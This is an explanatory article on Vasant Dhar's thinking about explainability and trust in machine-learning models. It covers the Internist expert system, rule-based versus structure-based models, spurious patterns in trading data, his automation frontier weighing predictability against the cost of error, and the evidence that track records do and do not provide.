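# Vasant Dhar on explainability and when to trust opaque machine-learning models

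## Expert systems that could explain themselves, 1979 to the late 1980s

Vasant Dhar is a professor at New York University, where he teaches business students and data scientists. According to his NYU Stern faculty profile, *Vasant Dhar*, he earned a degree in chemical engineering from the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi in 1978, joined NYU's business school in 1983, and received a doctorate in artificial intelligence from the University of Pittsburgh in 1984. In the 1990s he brought machine learning, in which programs find patterns in data, to Wall Street, and he later founded SCT Capital Management, a hedge fund that uses it to trade. His book *Thinking With Machines* came out in 2025. Sincere writes in *My Interview with AI Expert, Author, and Professor Vasant Dhar* that Dhar keeps returning to the question of when people should trust a machine over their own judgment. Part of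 that question is whether a machine must explain a decision before people rely on it.

Interpretability is the degree to which people can follow how a model itself works. A junk-mail filter is highly interpretable if it is a short list of rules, such as "junk if the sender is unknown and the message mentions a prize". If the filter is instead a network of a million numbers that a computer has adjusted to fit old mail, it is an opaque model, or black box, because an engineer can print every number and still not be able to follow how the filter classifies a message.

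Explainability is the ability to give understandable reasons for a model's decisions, whether the reasons come from the model itself or from a separate method. For example, a second program might delete words from a message one at a time and report that the filter would have let the message through without the word "prize". This gives the opaque filter some explainability but doesn't make it more interpretable. Another kind of evidence is the filter's track record, which compares its past decisions with what the messages turned out to be. Someone can check this record without understanding how the filter works.

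### Internist and the question "why?"

Dhar entered artificial intelligence in 1979 through Internist, an expert system, which is a program that reasons with explicitly recorded knowledge from human specialists. The computer scientist Harry Pople and the physician Jack Myers had developed it at Pittsburgh during the 1970s to diagnose illness across all of internal medicine. Dhar recalls that Myers asked the program why it had asked a certain question, and it replied that the answer would distinguish between its two leading hypotheses. This exchange drew Dhar to the field. Pople became a mentor, as did Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence and a Nobel laureate in economics.

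Builders of medical programs had reason to want such replies, because physicians who consult a colleague expect to argue, and to ask whether the colleague considered some factor or how much a finding mattered. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* concluded that most physicians would not accept a program that only collects data and delivers a final answer.

*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) described the procedure in enough detail to show how a program can arrive at a reply like the one Myers got. For each disease, Internist held a list of findings, called a profile, with two numbers beside each finding. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, was a rating of how strongly the finding suggests the disease, and the frequency, from 1 to 5, was a rating of how often patients with the disease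 have the finding. Every finding also had an import, from 1 to 5, which was a rating of how important it is to explain that finding in any patient.

The program converted these numbers into points. A disease gained between 1 and 80 points for each of the patient's findings that it explained, depending on evoking strength. It lost between 1 and 30 points for each finding on its profile that the patient turned out not to have, depending on frequency, and between 2 and 40 points for each finding it left unexplained, depending on import.

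An invented example using Internist's real point scale shows the effect. A patient has jaundice, which diseases A and B can both cause. Jaundice has an evoking strength of 2 for each disease, which is worth 10 points. The program has no information yet on fever or itching. Fever appears on both profiles with the same numbers (evoking strength 1, frequency 3), so its presence gives each disease 4 points and its absence takes away 7. Itching appears only on A's profile (evoking strength 3, frequency 4) and has an import of 3. If the patient itches, A gains 20 points and B loses 10, but if not, A loses 15 and B's score doesn't change.

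| What the program learns | Score of A | Score of B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaundice only | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Jaundice, and fever | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Jaundice, and no fever | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Jaundice, and itching | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Jaundice, and no itching | −5 | 10 | 15 |

The useful question here is about itching, because either answer would separate the two diseases' scores, while an answer about fever would leave them level. Internist chose its questions this way when two to four diseases were within 45 points of the leading one. If five or more were that close, it asked about findings common in those diseases, so that a few negative answers might eliminate some of them. If the runner-up was 46 to 89 points behind, it looked for findings specific to the leading disease. It settled on a diagnosis once the leading disease was 90 points ahead of the next, so in the invented case it would keep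 asking questions.

The program could answer Myers because, when it asked a question, it already held the names of the leading diseases and the strategy it was using to choose questions. To answer "why?", it only had to print them, and they were the actual reason for the question. If the scores had been further apart, the program would have followed another strategy, probably asked something else, and printed a different reason. A justification written afterward can sound just as good without having played any part in the decision.

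Pople (1982), in *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems*, argued that skilled physicians work in much the same way. He borrowed Simon's idea that much of solving a messy problem is giving it a structure. An architect with a blank sheet does this by adopting constraints, and a physician does it by turning "what is wrong with this patient?" into a choice among a few diseases. That choice then determines which facts are worth having. For instance, hepatitis B antigen in the blood means little by itself, because many healthy people carry the virus. But it may settle the diagnosis when a patient has serious liver disease and the physician is already considering several kinds of liver inflammation. If the value of a fact depends on the hypotheses being considered, then naming those hypotheses is a proper answer to "why do you ask?".

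A transcript from May 1981, which Miller and colleagues printed with their own comments, shows the program working on a real case. From about fifty findings in a woman over 55, it narrowed the diagnosis to two liver diseases, chronic active hepatitis and primary biliary cirrhosis. It printed the word "discriminate" with both names and asked about blood cholesterol, because a high level would favour cirrhosis and a low one hepatitis. The published case gave no cholesterol value, so the program asked about fatty deposits in the skin and misshapen red blood cells, and eventually concluded that the patient had hepatitis. Along the way it asked about urea in the blood, because it was about to request a urine test that kidney failure can make unreliable. Without the comment explaining this, a physician could easily have thought the program had started investigating kidney disease.

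The authors had to supply the comment by hand, which suggests some caution about Dhar's anecdote. An editorial note to a reprint of the study lists improvements Internist needed before clinical use, including changes that would let it explain its "thinking". The exchange with Myers is probably better evidence of what the design made possible than of what users could rely on.

The reasons Internist gave also lacked causal detail. It could report that itching separates disease A from disease B, but it had no account of why A makes people itch. Miller and colleagues called the program's way of linking a patient's findings to causes shallow. Once it had concluded that a patient had a disease, it attributed every finding on that disease's profile to the disease. In one case it attributed low potassium to a brain disorder that follows liver failure, although low potassium helps bring on that disorder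 and needed its own explanation. Such misattributions were the program's most frequent fault in the evaluation, with six instances.

The evaluation gave Internist a short track record on 19 difficult hospital cases, which had 43 major diagnoses between them. Internist got 25 right, including those it only ranked first on an unresolved list. The hospital's clinicians got 28, and the specialists who discussed the cases got 35. The selection helped the program, since the authors left out 23 other cases that involved diseases missing from its knowledge base. They still judged it too unreliable for clinical use, even though its line of reasoning was orderly and traceable.

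### From rules to working models

Dhar's own early research moved from medicine to manufacturing. In *Rule-Based Versus Structure-Based Models for Explaining and Generating Expert Behavior* (*Communications of the ACM*, 1987), Dhar and Pople reported on a project with a computer manufacturer whose planners had to work out the labour, space and capital that future production would need. The researchers began in the standard way, by asking experienced planners for their rules and programming them. When they compared the programs with the planners on real cases, the programs did not match what the planners did.

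Under one of the rules, if more material is going through the plant, it is likely (0.8) that the plant needs more labour. The number expresses the expert's confidence. A planner, if pressed, would add that the plant might need no extra labour if managers changed the work rules, improved the layout, or sent part of the production elsewhere. The figure of 0.8 combines all of these conditions into one number and so hides them. A program that reasons with the rule can truthfully cite it when asked for a reason, but the citation leaves out the assumptions on which the rule depends.

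One fix is to add exceptions to the rule, so that more labour follows unless the plant sends work elsewhere, the layout changes, and so on. Dhar and Pople thought this workable in principle but hopeless in a business that keeps changing, because the exceptions multiply and somebody has to keep them all up to date.

Their alternative was to represent the factory itself. In a structure-based model, the program represents a system's parts and their connections, and derives the behaviour of the whole from them. The paper's example is a factory process for testing modules, the circuit assemblies that go into a computer. Each module goes through a test for assembly faults, then a functional test of its components, then a test at full operating speed. The model records what flows into and out of each test and what resources each testing method uses. In one illustration, the functional test takes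 in 110 modules, passes 100 to the speed test and sends 10 to repair, using three units of labour per incoming module.

Suppose a planner now asks what happens if volume doubles. The program starts at the point of change and follows the effect through the connections. If the proportions stay the same, the functional test takes in 220 modules, passes 200 and sends 20 to repair, and its labour rises from 330 units to 660. A planner who doubts the total can trace it back test by test. The rule about throughput might give a similar answer if its hidden assumptions hold.

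Suppose instead that the company moves part of its module production to another plant. Module checking may then disappear from the factory. The user removes that part of the model, the program repairs the connections around the gap, and the next calculation shows no extra labour for assembling or checking modules. The old rule would still predict that more labour was likely. This also explained why different planners, and sometimes the same planner on different days, had given different rules in interviews for situations that looked identical. Dhar and Pople found that the planners were often assuming different factory arrangements, and that each rule fairly summarised one of them.

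"Explaining" in the paper's title refers mainly to accounting for what experts do, but the program, PLANET, could also give reasons for its own choices. It stored a justification with every choice, either the earlier choices that had forced it or the preference used to pick it from the alternatives. When a user withdrew a choice, the program could find whatever depended on it. These justifications give a much deeper explanation than a rule with a number attached. However, the evidence for the method comes from a single planning problem, and the authors wrote that they needed more before extending it to others. People also still had to supply every component and constraint.

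### Why the approach stalled

That dependence on people is central to Dhar's (2023) history of the field, *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*. He calls the main obstacle the "knowledge engineering bottleneck". Experts know more than they can state, so extracting reliable knowledge from them was slow, and their collaborations with programmers could last years or decades. Internist's knowledge base, for example, had taken 15 person-years of work by 1982 and held over 500 disease profiles and some 3,550 findings. Miller and colleagues estimated that it still covered only 70 to 75 per cent of the major diagnoses in internal medicine.

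The next difficulty in Dhar's account was uncertainty, which was hard to express in rules and harder to combine when several uncertain rules applied at once. Internist had trouble here too. Patients with a raised blood level of a certain form of bilirubin, a bile pigment, usually have bilirubin in the urine as well, so the second finding adds little to the first. The program counted both in full, and so gave too much weight to the most common explanation.

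Large systems also became brittle. The 2024 journal version of *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* adds that rules that were sensible in isolation often had unexpected and undesirable results when combined with many others. Readability was therefore of limited use even at the time, because a person could read any rule in a big system and still fail to foresee what the rules would do together. Expert systems also made common-sense errors and were hard to evaluate.

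From the late 1980s, as data became plentiful, researchers turned to programs that learn relationships from examples. People no longer had to state everything they knew, and accurate prediction became the test of whether a program had learned. Dhar describes the drawback as "a loss of transparency in what the machine has learned". Some learning methods produce if-then rules that people can read, but the loss is severe in neural networks, where the knowledge lies in the weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between simple computing units. An expert system stored each relationship separately, whereas in a deep network they are "smeared across the weights", and it is difficult to say what any one connection means.

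Readable rules made mistakes easier to find and correct, as Dhar's own example happens to show. His rule links excess bilirubin to high pallor. A physician would probably object at once, because excess bilirubin turns the skin yellow, and pallor more often points to anaemia. An engineer could then find the line containing the rule and change it. A neural network that had learned the same mistaken association from its data would have no such line to change.

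## Patterns found before their reasons: machine learning on Wall Street since the 1990s

Unlike an expert system, a machine-learning program can find a relationship before anyone knows why it exists. Dhar conjectures that patterns often emerge before the reasons for them become apparent. In *Data Science and Prediction* (2012), he takes this wording from a 2001 paper on financial forecasting that he wrote with D. Chou, and remarks that the idea resonates with people in finance, marketing and even health care.

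Dhar says patterns come before their reasons because people don't know what to ask. In his example, a health-care database shows that 5 per cent of patients with type 2 diabetes develop complications. An analyst could easily look up the complication rate among patients over 36 who take more than five medications, but few would think of that combination unless a program had already found an unusually high rate there.

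### Thursday shoppers and calm markets

One of the two cases behind the conjecture comes from the market research company A.C. Nielsen. Its data showed that older women in the northeastern United States shopped on Thursdays. The reason turned out to be that Thursday was coupon day.

The other case comes from a trading group at Morgan Stanley, where Dhar ran his first experiment in finance while on leave from his university. *Is 2016 the year you let robots manage your money?* (Lorica, 2016) quotes his description of it. Dhar jokes that all he knew about markets at the time was that prices go up and down. He took the record of all the trades, added information about the state of the market at the time of each one, and ran two learning methods on the result, a genetic algorithm and tree induction.

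Tree induction looks for the single condition that best separates good outcomes from bad ones, then repeats the search inside each resulting group. In an invented example, 400 trades earned an average of $150 each. Splitting them by weekday gives 80 Monday trades that averaged $154 and 320 others that averaged $149, a small difference. Splitting them by how calm the market was gives 100 trades that averaged $300 and 300 that averaged $100, so the program chooses this split. A genetic algorithm starts with a random collection of rules, scores each on the past trades, and makes new rules by combining parts of the best ones and adding small random changes. It can find pairs of conditions that matter only in combination, which tree induction may miss because it picks one condition at a time.

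In Dhar's data, trades were three times as profitable when 30-day volatility, a measure of how much prices had moved over the previous 30 days, was in its lowest quartile. He took the finding to a meeting, where it started a lively discussion, but the group needed several months to find the reasons for it.

This rule was transparent, since a trader could read it in one line and apply it by hand. But it did not show why calm market conditions should have suited those trades. An engineer who makes a model completely transparent may therefore still be unable to tell an investor why its pattern exists.

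Two successful cases are also weak support for a general claim about patterns, because people remember the puzzling results that later made sense and tend to forget those that disappeared before anyone could explain them. The conjecture is more convincing as a description of how discoveries happen than as a reason to expect an explanation.

### Chance patterns

Many puzzling results have no reason behind them. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 worthless trading rules and accepts a rule if a worthless one would match its past results only 5 per cent of the time. About 50 will pass by luck, and nothing in their past results will show that it was luck.

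A computer can easily test far more than 1,000 rules. In *Prediction in Financial Markets*, Dhar (2011) used 68 variables describing recent prices, which form 2,278 different pairs. If a program tries ten cut-off points for each variable, and tests values both above and below each one, it has 400 possible rules per pair and about 911,000 in total. If all of them were worthless, more than 45,000 would still pass a 5 per cent test by chance. *Data mining fool’s gold* makes the general objection that large data sets inevitably contain many patterns, and that algorithms have no effective way of telling the useful ones from coincidences. Dhar largely agrees. He wrote in 2012 that learning methods also pick up the noise in data and often cannot distinguish it from the signal.

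The standard defence is to test the surviving rules on data that was not used to find them. Of the 50 lucky rules, only two or three should pass a second 5 per cent test. The researcher could also make the first test stricter. A threshold of 0.005 per cent (5 per cent divided by 1,000) would leave less than a one-in-twenty chance that any worthless rule passes, although it would also reject many real but weak patterns. Fresh data is scarce in finance, however. Each time a researcher tests another batch of rules on the same held-out years, those years become part of the search.

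A reason can serve as a second check on a pattern, because a good one has implications beyond that pattern. If coupons explain the Thursday shopping, the peak should fall on a different day in places where coupons come out on a different day, and it should move if a shop moves its coupons. An analyst can test both predictions with data not used to find the pattern, and a coincidence would probably fail.

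The table adds ten real rules to the 1,000 worthless ones in the invented example. It assumes that eight of the ten pass the first test, and that a check on a proposed reason succeeds for three quarters of the real rules and a tenth of the worthless ones.

| Stage | Real rules left | Worthless rules left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| After the 5 per cent test | 8 | 50 | 14% |
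| After an independent check of the reason | 6 | 5 | 55% |
| After someone makes up a plausible story for every rule instead | 8 | 50 | 14% |

The independent check raises the share of real rules from about one in seven to just over half, which is a much better basis for a large bet but still a poor one. Gregory Piatetsky-Shapiro made a similar point in his foreword to Kovalerchuk and Vityaev's *Data Mining in Finance*, calling the ability to explain discovered rules "critical for avoiding spurious patterns" when the number of variables is very large.

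The last row shows why an invented reason is worse than none. The stories remove no worthless rules, but the researcher now believes in all 58 and will probably put more money behind them. Mind Matters (2020) uses sailors with scurvy to illustrate the temptation to invent reasons. Someone who searched enough data about them might find that the sick ones tended to have creased earlobes, short surnames and a fondness for pretzels, and then invent a theory linking all three to the disease. Researchers call this HARKing, short for hypothesising after the results are known.

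Dhar himself names this trap. His conjecture makes it hard to avoid, because anyone who finds the pattern first has to look for the reason afterwards. This does harm when nobody tests the reason on anything except the pattern that suggested it. The order alone is harmless, as with the coupon explanation, which also came second.

### How much explanation to require

A trader who waits several months for an explanation gives up several months of profit if the pattern is real, and the pattern may be gone by then. In the 2011 study, Dhar argued that because markets keep producing new patterns, it is practical to "find patterns on a large scale efficiently, deploy them, and move on" rather than put great effort into a theory that will soon be obsolete.

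The study tested this approach with small rules that each apply only in rare situations. One illustrative rule, which covers 30 cases out of 1,000, predicts a high return in the next period if returns over the last two periods and over the last five are both above a threshold. Dhar limited every rule to two variables and three conditions, partly because rules with many conditions tend to fit past data too closely, and partly because he wanted people to be able to interpret them easily. He then tested the rules on twelve stock indices, using data from outside the period in which the rules were found. On average, the rules performed better in rarer situations, scoring 0.29 when they covered 0.5 per cent of the data, 0.12 at 2 per cent and 0.02 at 10 per cent. They failed on Germany's DAX 30 index at every level of coverage.

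These results show that a collection of rules can be useful before anyone has explained each one. Dhar attributed disappointing performance on new data partly to rules that had fitted noise and partly to the future being different from the past. More testing on old data helps with the noise, but much less with a real pattern that is about to stop. Explanation could still help in that case, because a trader would want to know what had kept the pattern going.

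The carry trade, one of the study's examples, shows how knowing why a strategy makes money can help a trader. The trader borrows a currency with a low interest rate and holds one with a high rate. With rates of 1 and 5 per cent, the trade earns 4 per cent a year if the exchange rate does not change, but a 20 per cent fall in the second currency wipes out about five years of gains. If the profit is compensation for that risk, the trader knows to watch for such a fall. The same applies to selling options that pay out only in a crash. The seller collects small, steady premiums until a crash comes, as it did in September and October 2008. A trading record that ended in August of that year would have given little warning.

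Dhar suggested that his own small rules might work for a similar reason, by taking risks when others are too frightened to. Other investors may have frozen after a shock, been forced to sell, or had their limits tightened by risk managers in unusual conditions. These explanations are sensible, but Dhar presented them only as plausible, and the study did not test them against each other. They were unconfirmed, like the coupon explanation before anyone looked up which day the coupons came out.

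Dhar was already treating explanation as a matter of degree in the 1990s. *Seven Methods for Transforming Corporate Data into Business Intelligence* (1996, copyright 1997), which he wrote with Roger Stein, gave managers criteria for choosing among techniques such as neural networks, rule-based systems and genetic algorithms. Stein also worked on artificial intelligence in the financial industry. The two published a textbook version, *Intelligent Decision Support Methods*, in 1997.

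Kovalerchuk and Vityaev describe a scheme they took from Dhar and Stein's 1997 work. A manager lists the qualities that a problem calls for, then compares them with what each technique offers on the same scales. The scales include explainability, tolerance for sparse data, flexibility (how easily people can update a system for new investments or strategies) and scalability (how easily a prototype grows to realistic size). Neural networks rate low on explainability, which Kovalerchuk and Vityaev list among the networks' shortcomings for forecasting share prices.

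The scheme treats explainability as one quality to weigh against others. A low rating rules out a technique only if the problem needs a high one. A manager who has to justify each decision to a client might reject a neural network because its decisions are hard to explain, while another with little need for reasons might accept it for its other strengths. The ratings are rough, and Kovalerchuk and Vityaev concede that experts will disagree about some of them, although they report a consensus that neural networks have poor explainability. A later guide from the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, similarly recommends models with built-in explanations for regulatory and risk work, where people put interpretability ahead of predictive accuracy.

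### What investors ask

A fund manager also has to satisfy investors who never see the model. Dhar says they ask him what the story is and when the system will fail. He calls answering these questions sense-making, which means working out what a model is doing, why it works and when it doesn't.

He often answers by comparing a new system to ones that investors already know, such as trend following. A trend follower buys what has been rising and sells what has been falling. The strategy makes money when prices move in one direction for long periods, and loses when they keep reversing, because it buys just before each fall and sells just before each rise. An investor who hears that a new system behaves much like this gets a story about the system and a list of conditions in which it does badly, without having to follow the model's calculations.

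Investors can also test the comparison by checking whether the new system made and lost money in the same months as established trend followers. But a match shows only that the systems performed alike in past market conditions. Two systems can have similar returns for years because they happened to hold similar positions, then diverge in a kind of market that is new to both.

The difficulty came up again in October 2017, when Dhar spoke at a conference about whether people can trust machines to invest. The host, the financial software company Numerix, summarised the talk in *Data Science Visionary Convinces on Transformative Power of Artificial Intelligence*. According to Numerix's summary, the limited "explainability" of trading systems can impede trust and keep money managers from handing over every decision without human supervision, and managers find it hard to tell a client how and why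 a model would perform under different market conditions. The passage is in Numerix's words and doesn't attribute the claim directly to Dhar, so it is weaker evidence of his view than his own statements.

Asked in August 2026 whether explanation increases trust, Dhar said that it does, and that he is less sure a pattern will last when he cannot explain it. This is compatible with his 2011 advice to deploy patterns and move on, if a missing explanation means that a trader should stake less on a rule but may still use it. That reading is an inference. Staking less on unexplained rules would suit a fund that spreads its money over many small rules, where no single rule has to last, better than a fund that depends on one large model.

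## Trust from error rates and the cost of error, from 2013

For Dhar, successful prediction gives an investor reason to rely on a trading rule the investor cannot explain. In the version of *Data Science and Prediction* that *Communications of the ACM* published in December 2013, Dhar wrote that predictive power makes a finding fit to act on. He drew on the philosopher Karl Popper, who admired theories that made bold predictions, such as Einstein's theory of relativity, and distrusted theories that only explained.

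Popper's targets included the psychologist Alfred Adler, whose theory could explain opposite acts by the same feeling of inferiority. On this theory, a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it needs to prove that he dares to commit the crime, and a man who dies trying to save the child needs to prove that he dares to attempt the rescue. Because the theory can account for either act afterwards, nobody could have used it to predict which would happen. Dhar returned to Popper in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and made accurate prediction the criterion for what counts as knowledge in machine learning.

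Dhar did set a limit in 2013, writing that anyone who wants to draw conclusions about causes has to understand the story behind the data. For example, diabetes patients who take many medicines may develop complications more often because they were sicker to begin with. An insurer can still use the number of medicines to predict who will need care, but a doctor who cut the number might do no good.

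The accuracy people need also varies by field. Dhar noted that social scientists would consider a model quite good if it was right 95 per cent of the time, while space shuttle engineers could not accept a 5 per cent chance of error.

### The automation frontier

In an interview with Gerry Baker of *The Wall Street Journal* about his 2025 book, Dhar recalled asking himself why he trusted an algorithm with his money but hesitated to trust one with his health, or to take his hands off the wheel of a driverless car. His answer was the cost of error. He had built a framework around it in a May 2016 *Harvard Business Review* article, *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To*.

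The framework is a chart with two axes. The horizontal axis is predictability, which Dhar defines as how much better than chance today's best systems should perform on a problem. Long-term investing is close to a coin toss, and high-frequency trading, in which computers hold investments for minutes or hours, is slightly more predictable. Spam filtering is much more predictable than both, though filters still make many mistakes. Driverless cars are near the high end because engineers understand the physics of driving. The vertical axis is the cost of each error, in money or another unit that suits the problem.

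An upward-sloping line, the automation frontier, divides the chart. Machines can make the decisions below it, and people should keep those above it. The worse the consequences of an error, the more predictable a decision must be before it is automated. High-frequency trading falls below the line despite its low predictability, because one bad trade costs little. A spam filter's errors also do little harm, provided it rarely blocks legitimate mail. Diabetes prediction was above the line in 2016 because even the best systems produced too many missed cases, which can end in the loss of a limb, and too many false alarms, which can lead to needless tests or drugs. Driverless cars have high predictability, but their errors can do great harm, so their position depends on how strict a line people draw. Dhar sketched a straight line and a stricter, curved one.

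Better data and algorithms move problems to the right on the chart, and Dhar expected genetic and other personal data to do this for diabetes. Heavier regulation raises the cost of an error, while limits on liability reduce it. He suggested that such limits might allow an insurance market for driverless cars to develop, which would reduce the cost further. People tolerate more errors from military drones than from cars on suburban roads, but drones would move on the chart if the public turned against them.

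Neither axis measures transparency. A short list of rules and a neural network occupy the same point if their errors are equally frequent and equally costly. Dhar discusses opacity only near the end of the article, when he turns to edge cases, situations that a machine encounters for the first time. His example is the obstacle that led to a minor accident with Google's self-driving car in February 2016. People use common sense in such situations, but with a machine "there remains significant uncertainty about what the machine has learned". He argued that the greater this uncertainty is, the more people will prefer to make the decision themselves.

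Dhar gave his advice on such systems in a TechCrunch article the same week, *How can we control intelligent systems no one fully understands?* (2016). Kinni (2016), in *Tech Savvy*, summarised it as three steps: study the errors the machine made in training, have an adversary try to trip it up, and estimate what different failures would cost. An engineer can take all three steps with an opaque model. But a readable model, like an expert system, would still have an advantage, because the engineer might spot a dangerous rule before it does any harm.

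### How low the error rate must be

Dhar gives no formula for the frontier, but a simple one can be derived from the average loss L that a user can tolerate per decision. If an error costs c and the system errs on a fraction p of its decisions, the average loss is p × c, so the user can accept the system as long as p is no more than L/c. If L is $1, the system may be wrong half the time when an error costs $2, but only once in a million decisions when an error costs $1 million. Dhar expresses a similar idea in a passage from his 2025 book that Acronym's *BTS* quotes. He writes that people who trust an algorithm have decided either that errors are rare enough to make their cost tolerable, or that they cost little enough to make a higher error rate acceptable.

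The formula uses the error rate, which is different from predictability. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000. A program that labels everybody healthy is wrong only 0.1 per cent of the time but has no predictive ability. If each missed case costs $1 million, the program's errors cost an average of $1,000 per person. A more useful program would also raise some false alarms, so the user would have to multiply the rate of each kind of error by its cost and add the results.

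Edge cases can account for most of a system's errors, even when they are rare. A driverless car might err once in 10 million ordinary decisions, but one time in five in edge cases, which make up one decision in 100,000. Its overall error rate would be about 2.1 in a million, more than twice the limit for a $1 million error, and about 95 per cent of its errors would come from edge cases. Tests in ordinary conditions would show an error rate of only a tenth of the limit.

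### Why a trader can be wrong almost half the time

Dhar told Baker that his trading algorithms are right between 50 and 54 per cent of the time, and that his high-frequency program won 51 or 52 per cent of its trades. In the simplest case, where each trade wins or loses $1, a wrong trade leaves the trader $2 worse off than a right one, so c is $2. A trader who was never wrong would make $1 a trade, so errors can cost an average of $1 a trade before the profit disappears. The formula therefore allows an error rate of up to 50 per cent, and a program that wins 52 per cent of its trades is within that limit because it errs on 48 per cent.

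The average profit is then only 4 cents a trade, but making many trades a day makes a daily profit fairly dependable. With 500 independent, equal bets a day, the program wins 260 and loses 240 on average, for a profit of $20. Luck typically shifts the number of wins by about 11 in either direction. The program wins more than 250 bets, and so makes money, on about 80 per cent of days.

This depends heavily on the bets being independent. If the 500 bets come in groups of 20 that always win or lose together, the trader effectively has 25 bets, and the chance of a profitable day falls to about 58 per cent. Trading costs of 4 cents a bet would eliminate the average profit.

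Losses must also stay small, as the carry trade showed. The World Economic Forum (2022) likewise warned that a single large error could wipe out an investor's capital, even with market-forecasting models that were about 95 per cent accurate in published research. For example, 95 gains of $1 and five losses of $30 add up to a loss of $55. Dhar set a similar condition in his answer to Baker, saying that he can afford to lose 48 or 49 per cent of the time if his bets are diversified.

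### How long a record must be

Over a short period, a program that wins 52 per cent of its trades is hard to tell from a coin toss. After about 2,400 tosses, a fair coin's share of heads would be more than two percentage points away from 50 per cent only one time in 20, so a 52 per cent win rate over that many trades begins to count as evidence. Even then, a program whose true win rate is 52 per cent has only an even chance of scoring that high. It needs about 4,900 trades to have an 80 per cent chance of passing the same one-in-20 test.

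The time this takes depends on how often the program trades, as the table shows for a year of 250 trading days.

| Win rate in the record | Trades needed to separate it from chance | At 500 trades a day | At one trade a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 9,600 | 19 days | 38 years |
| 52% | 2,400 | 5 days | 10 years |
| 54% | 600 | just over 1 day | 2.4 years |

Dhar's 2015 article "Should You Trust Your Money to a Robot?" divided investing along similar lines. That October, in an NYU Stern piece with the same title, he said the answer depends on how long the investor holds each investment. Machines had already taken over high-frequency trading, which involves many decisions and provides plenty of data to learn from. Long-term investors had more insight than machines, but most had still done poorly. His own research concerned investments held for weeks to months. He told the NYU Center for Data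 Science that machines cannot spot a one-of-a-kind opportunity because they rely on past data, and that most people cannot spot one either.

When errors are rare and costly, a system needs a much longer record to show that it can be trusted. If it completes n trials without a failure, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one failure occurs. In the Baker interview, Dhar put the accuracy of driverless cars at 99.999999 per cent, or one error in 100 million. He was probably speaking loosely, since confirming that figure would take about 300 million trials without a failure, all under conditions like those the cars will meet later.

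An accurate track record can also stop being a guide to future results. In the early 2000s Dhar ran a high-frequency program that rarely lost money until a change in regulation eliminated its advantage. He described it in *Machine learning won’t crack the stock market* (MarketWatch, 2020), where he advised investors to start with a program's actual track record. They should then ask whether it learned from enough data for the length of time it holds investments, whether its operator follows a well-specified process, how uncertain the models are, and whether the source of the profit is likely to last. None of these questions requires an explanation of a particular trade, although knowing why the strategy works would help answer the last one.

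A year earlier, in *A Money Manager's Past Performance Matters More Than Ever*, Dhar (2019) came closest to treating a track record as a substitute for explanation. He argued that an algorithm's past results reveal more than those of a human manager, who makes decisions in a variable and opaque way. If the algorithm always follows the same process, its results in one kind of market should indicate how it will do when similar conditions return. This advantage comes from consistency, so an opaque model can have it too, but it is smaller if the operator keeps retraining the model.

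The same essay warns about track records. The full text, in Financial Planning's *Voices*, describes an unnamed manager, Bernie Madoff, whose fraudulent returns showed no losing month in two years of market turmoil. His information ratio, which divides average return by how much the returns vary, was 4.34, against a long-run figure of about 0.4 for the S&P 500 index of large American companies and under 0.7 for Warren Buffett. Dhar therefore wanted evidence that a repeatable, verifiable process had produced a manager's record. He did not write that a record can replace an explanation, though one might infer that view from his framework.

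Describing a process also doesn't fully explain a decision. As a 2026 post from the CFA Institute points out, a manager who describes a pipeline tells a client how the firm makes decisions in general, but not why it made a particular decision when it did.

### What a good record can miss

Dhar would like medicine to keep records of this kind. He told Baker that two experienced urologists could not explain his high level of PSA, a blood protein that doctors use to screen for prostate cancer. He said a doctor should be able to tell him that 13,970 earlier patients had the same PSA trajectory, and what happened to them. If 20 per cent of those patients had developed cancer, the margin of error would be less than one percentage point. Dhar would then have a good basis for deciding what to do next, even without knowing why his level was high.

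The outcomes in such a database depend partly on how doctors treated the patients, so even an accurate record can be dangerous. The best-known case comes from Rich Caruana and colleagues' *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), which Dhar lists in the references of *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But another program, which produced readable rules, learned from the same data that asthma lowers a patient's risk. It did so because doctors had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. The researchers feared that the network had learned the same thing, along with other mistakes nobody could see, so they chose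 a simpler model for use with patients.

More testing on the hospitals' past cases would have confirmed the asthma rule, because the asthma patients in those cases had also received intensive care. Suppose that 5 per cent of patients with asthma die with intensive care and 20 per cent without it, compared with 10 per cent of other patients. The model correctly ranks asthma patients as safer until a hospital uses it to send them home, and then four times as many die. A record of what happens when people act on the predictions would eventually expose the error, but only after more patients had died. Dhar's 2013 caution about patients on many medicines applies here, and his cost axis would also keep doctors involved. But the doctors could not have used error rates or error costs to work out which prediction to doubt.

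Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people can avoid opaque models for many high-stakes decisions. In the interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (AIhub, 2026), she accepts them where mistakes matter little, or where a person can check the output, as when someone corrects a program's outline of an organ on a scan. But for loans, criminal risk and many medical problems, she says the data are so noisy that a simple model predicts as well as a complex one. She and her collaborators have proved this under fairly general conditions. In such cases, an opaque model would add risk without improving accuracy.

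Her own experience supports the stronger claim that simple models can be more accurate than opaque ones. When she worked on maintaining New York's power grid, an opaque model recommended repairs that made no sense. She switched to simple models that the power engineers could read. The engineers found faults in the models and the data, and accuracy rose well above the opaque model's.

Markets, where Dhar works, are also noisy, but the evidence there is less favourable to simple models than Rudin's argument would suggest. Gu, Kelly and Xiu, whose study the CFA Institute post cites, found that neural networks and methods based on decision trees predicted stock returns better than linear models. Rudin also concedes that nobody yet knows what interpretability would mean for large language models.

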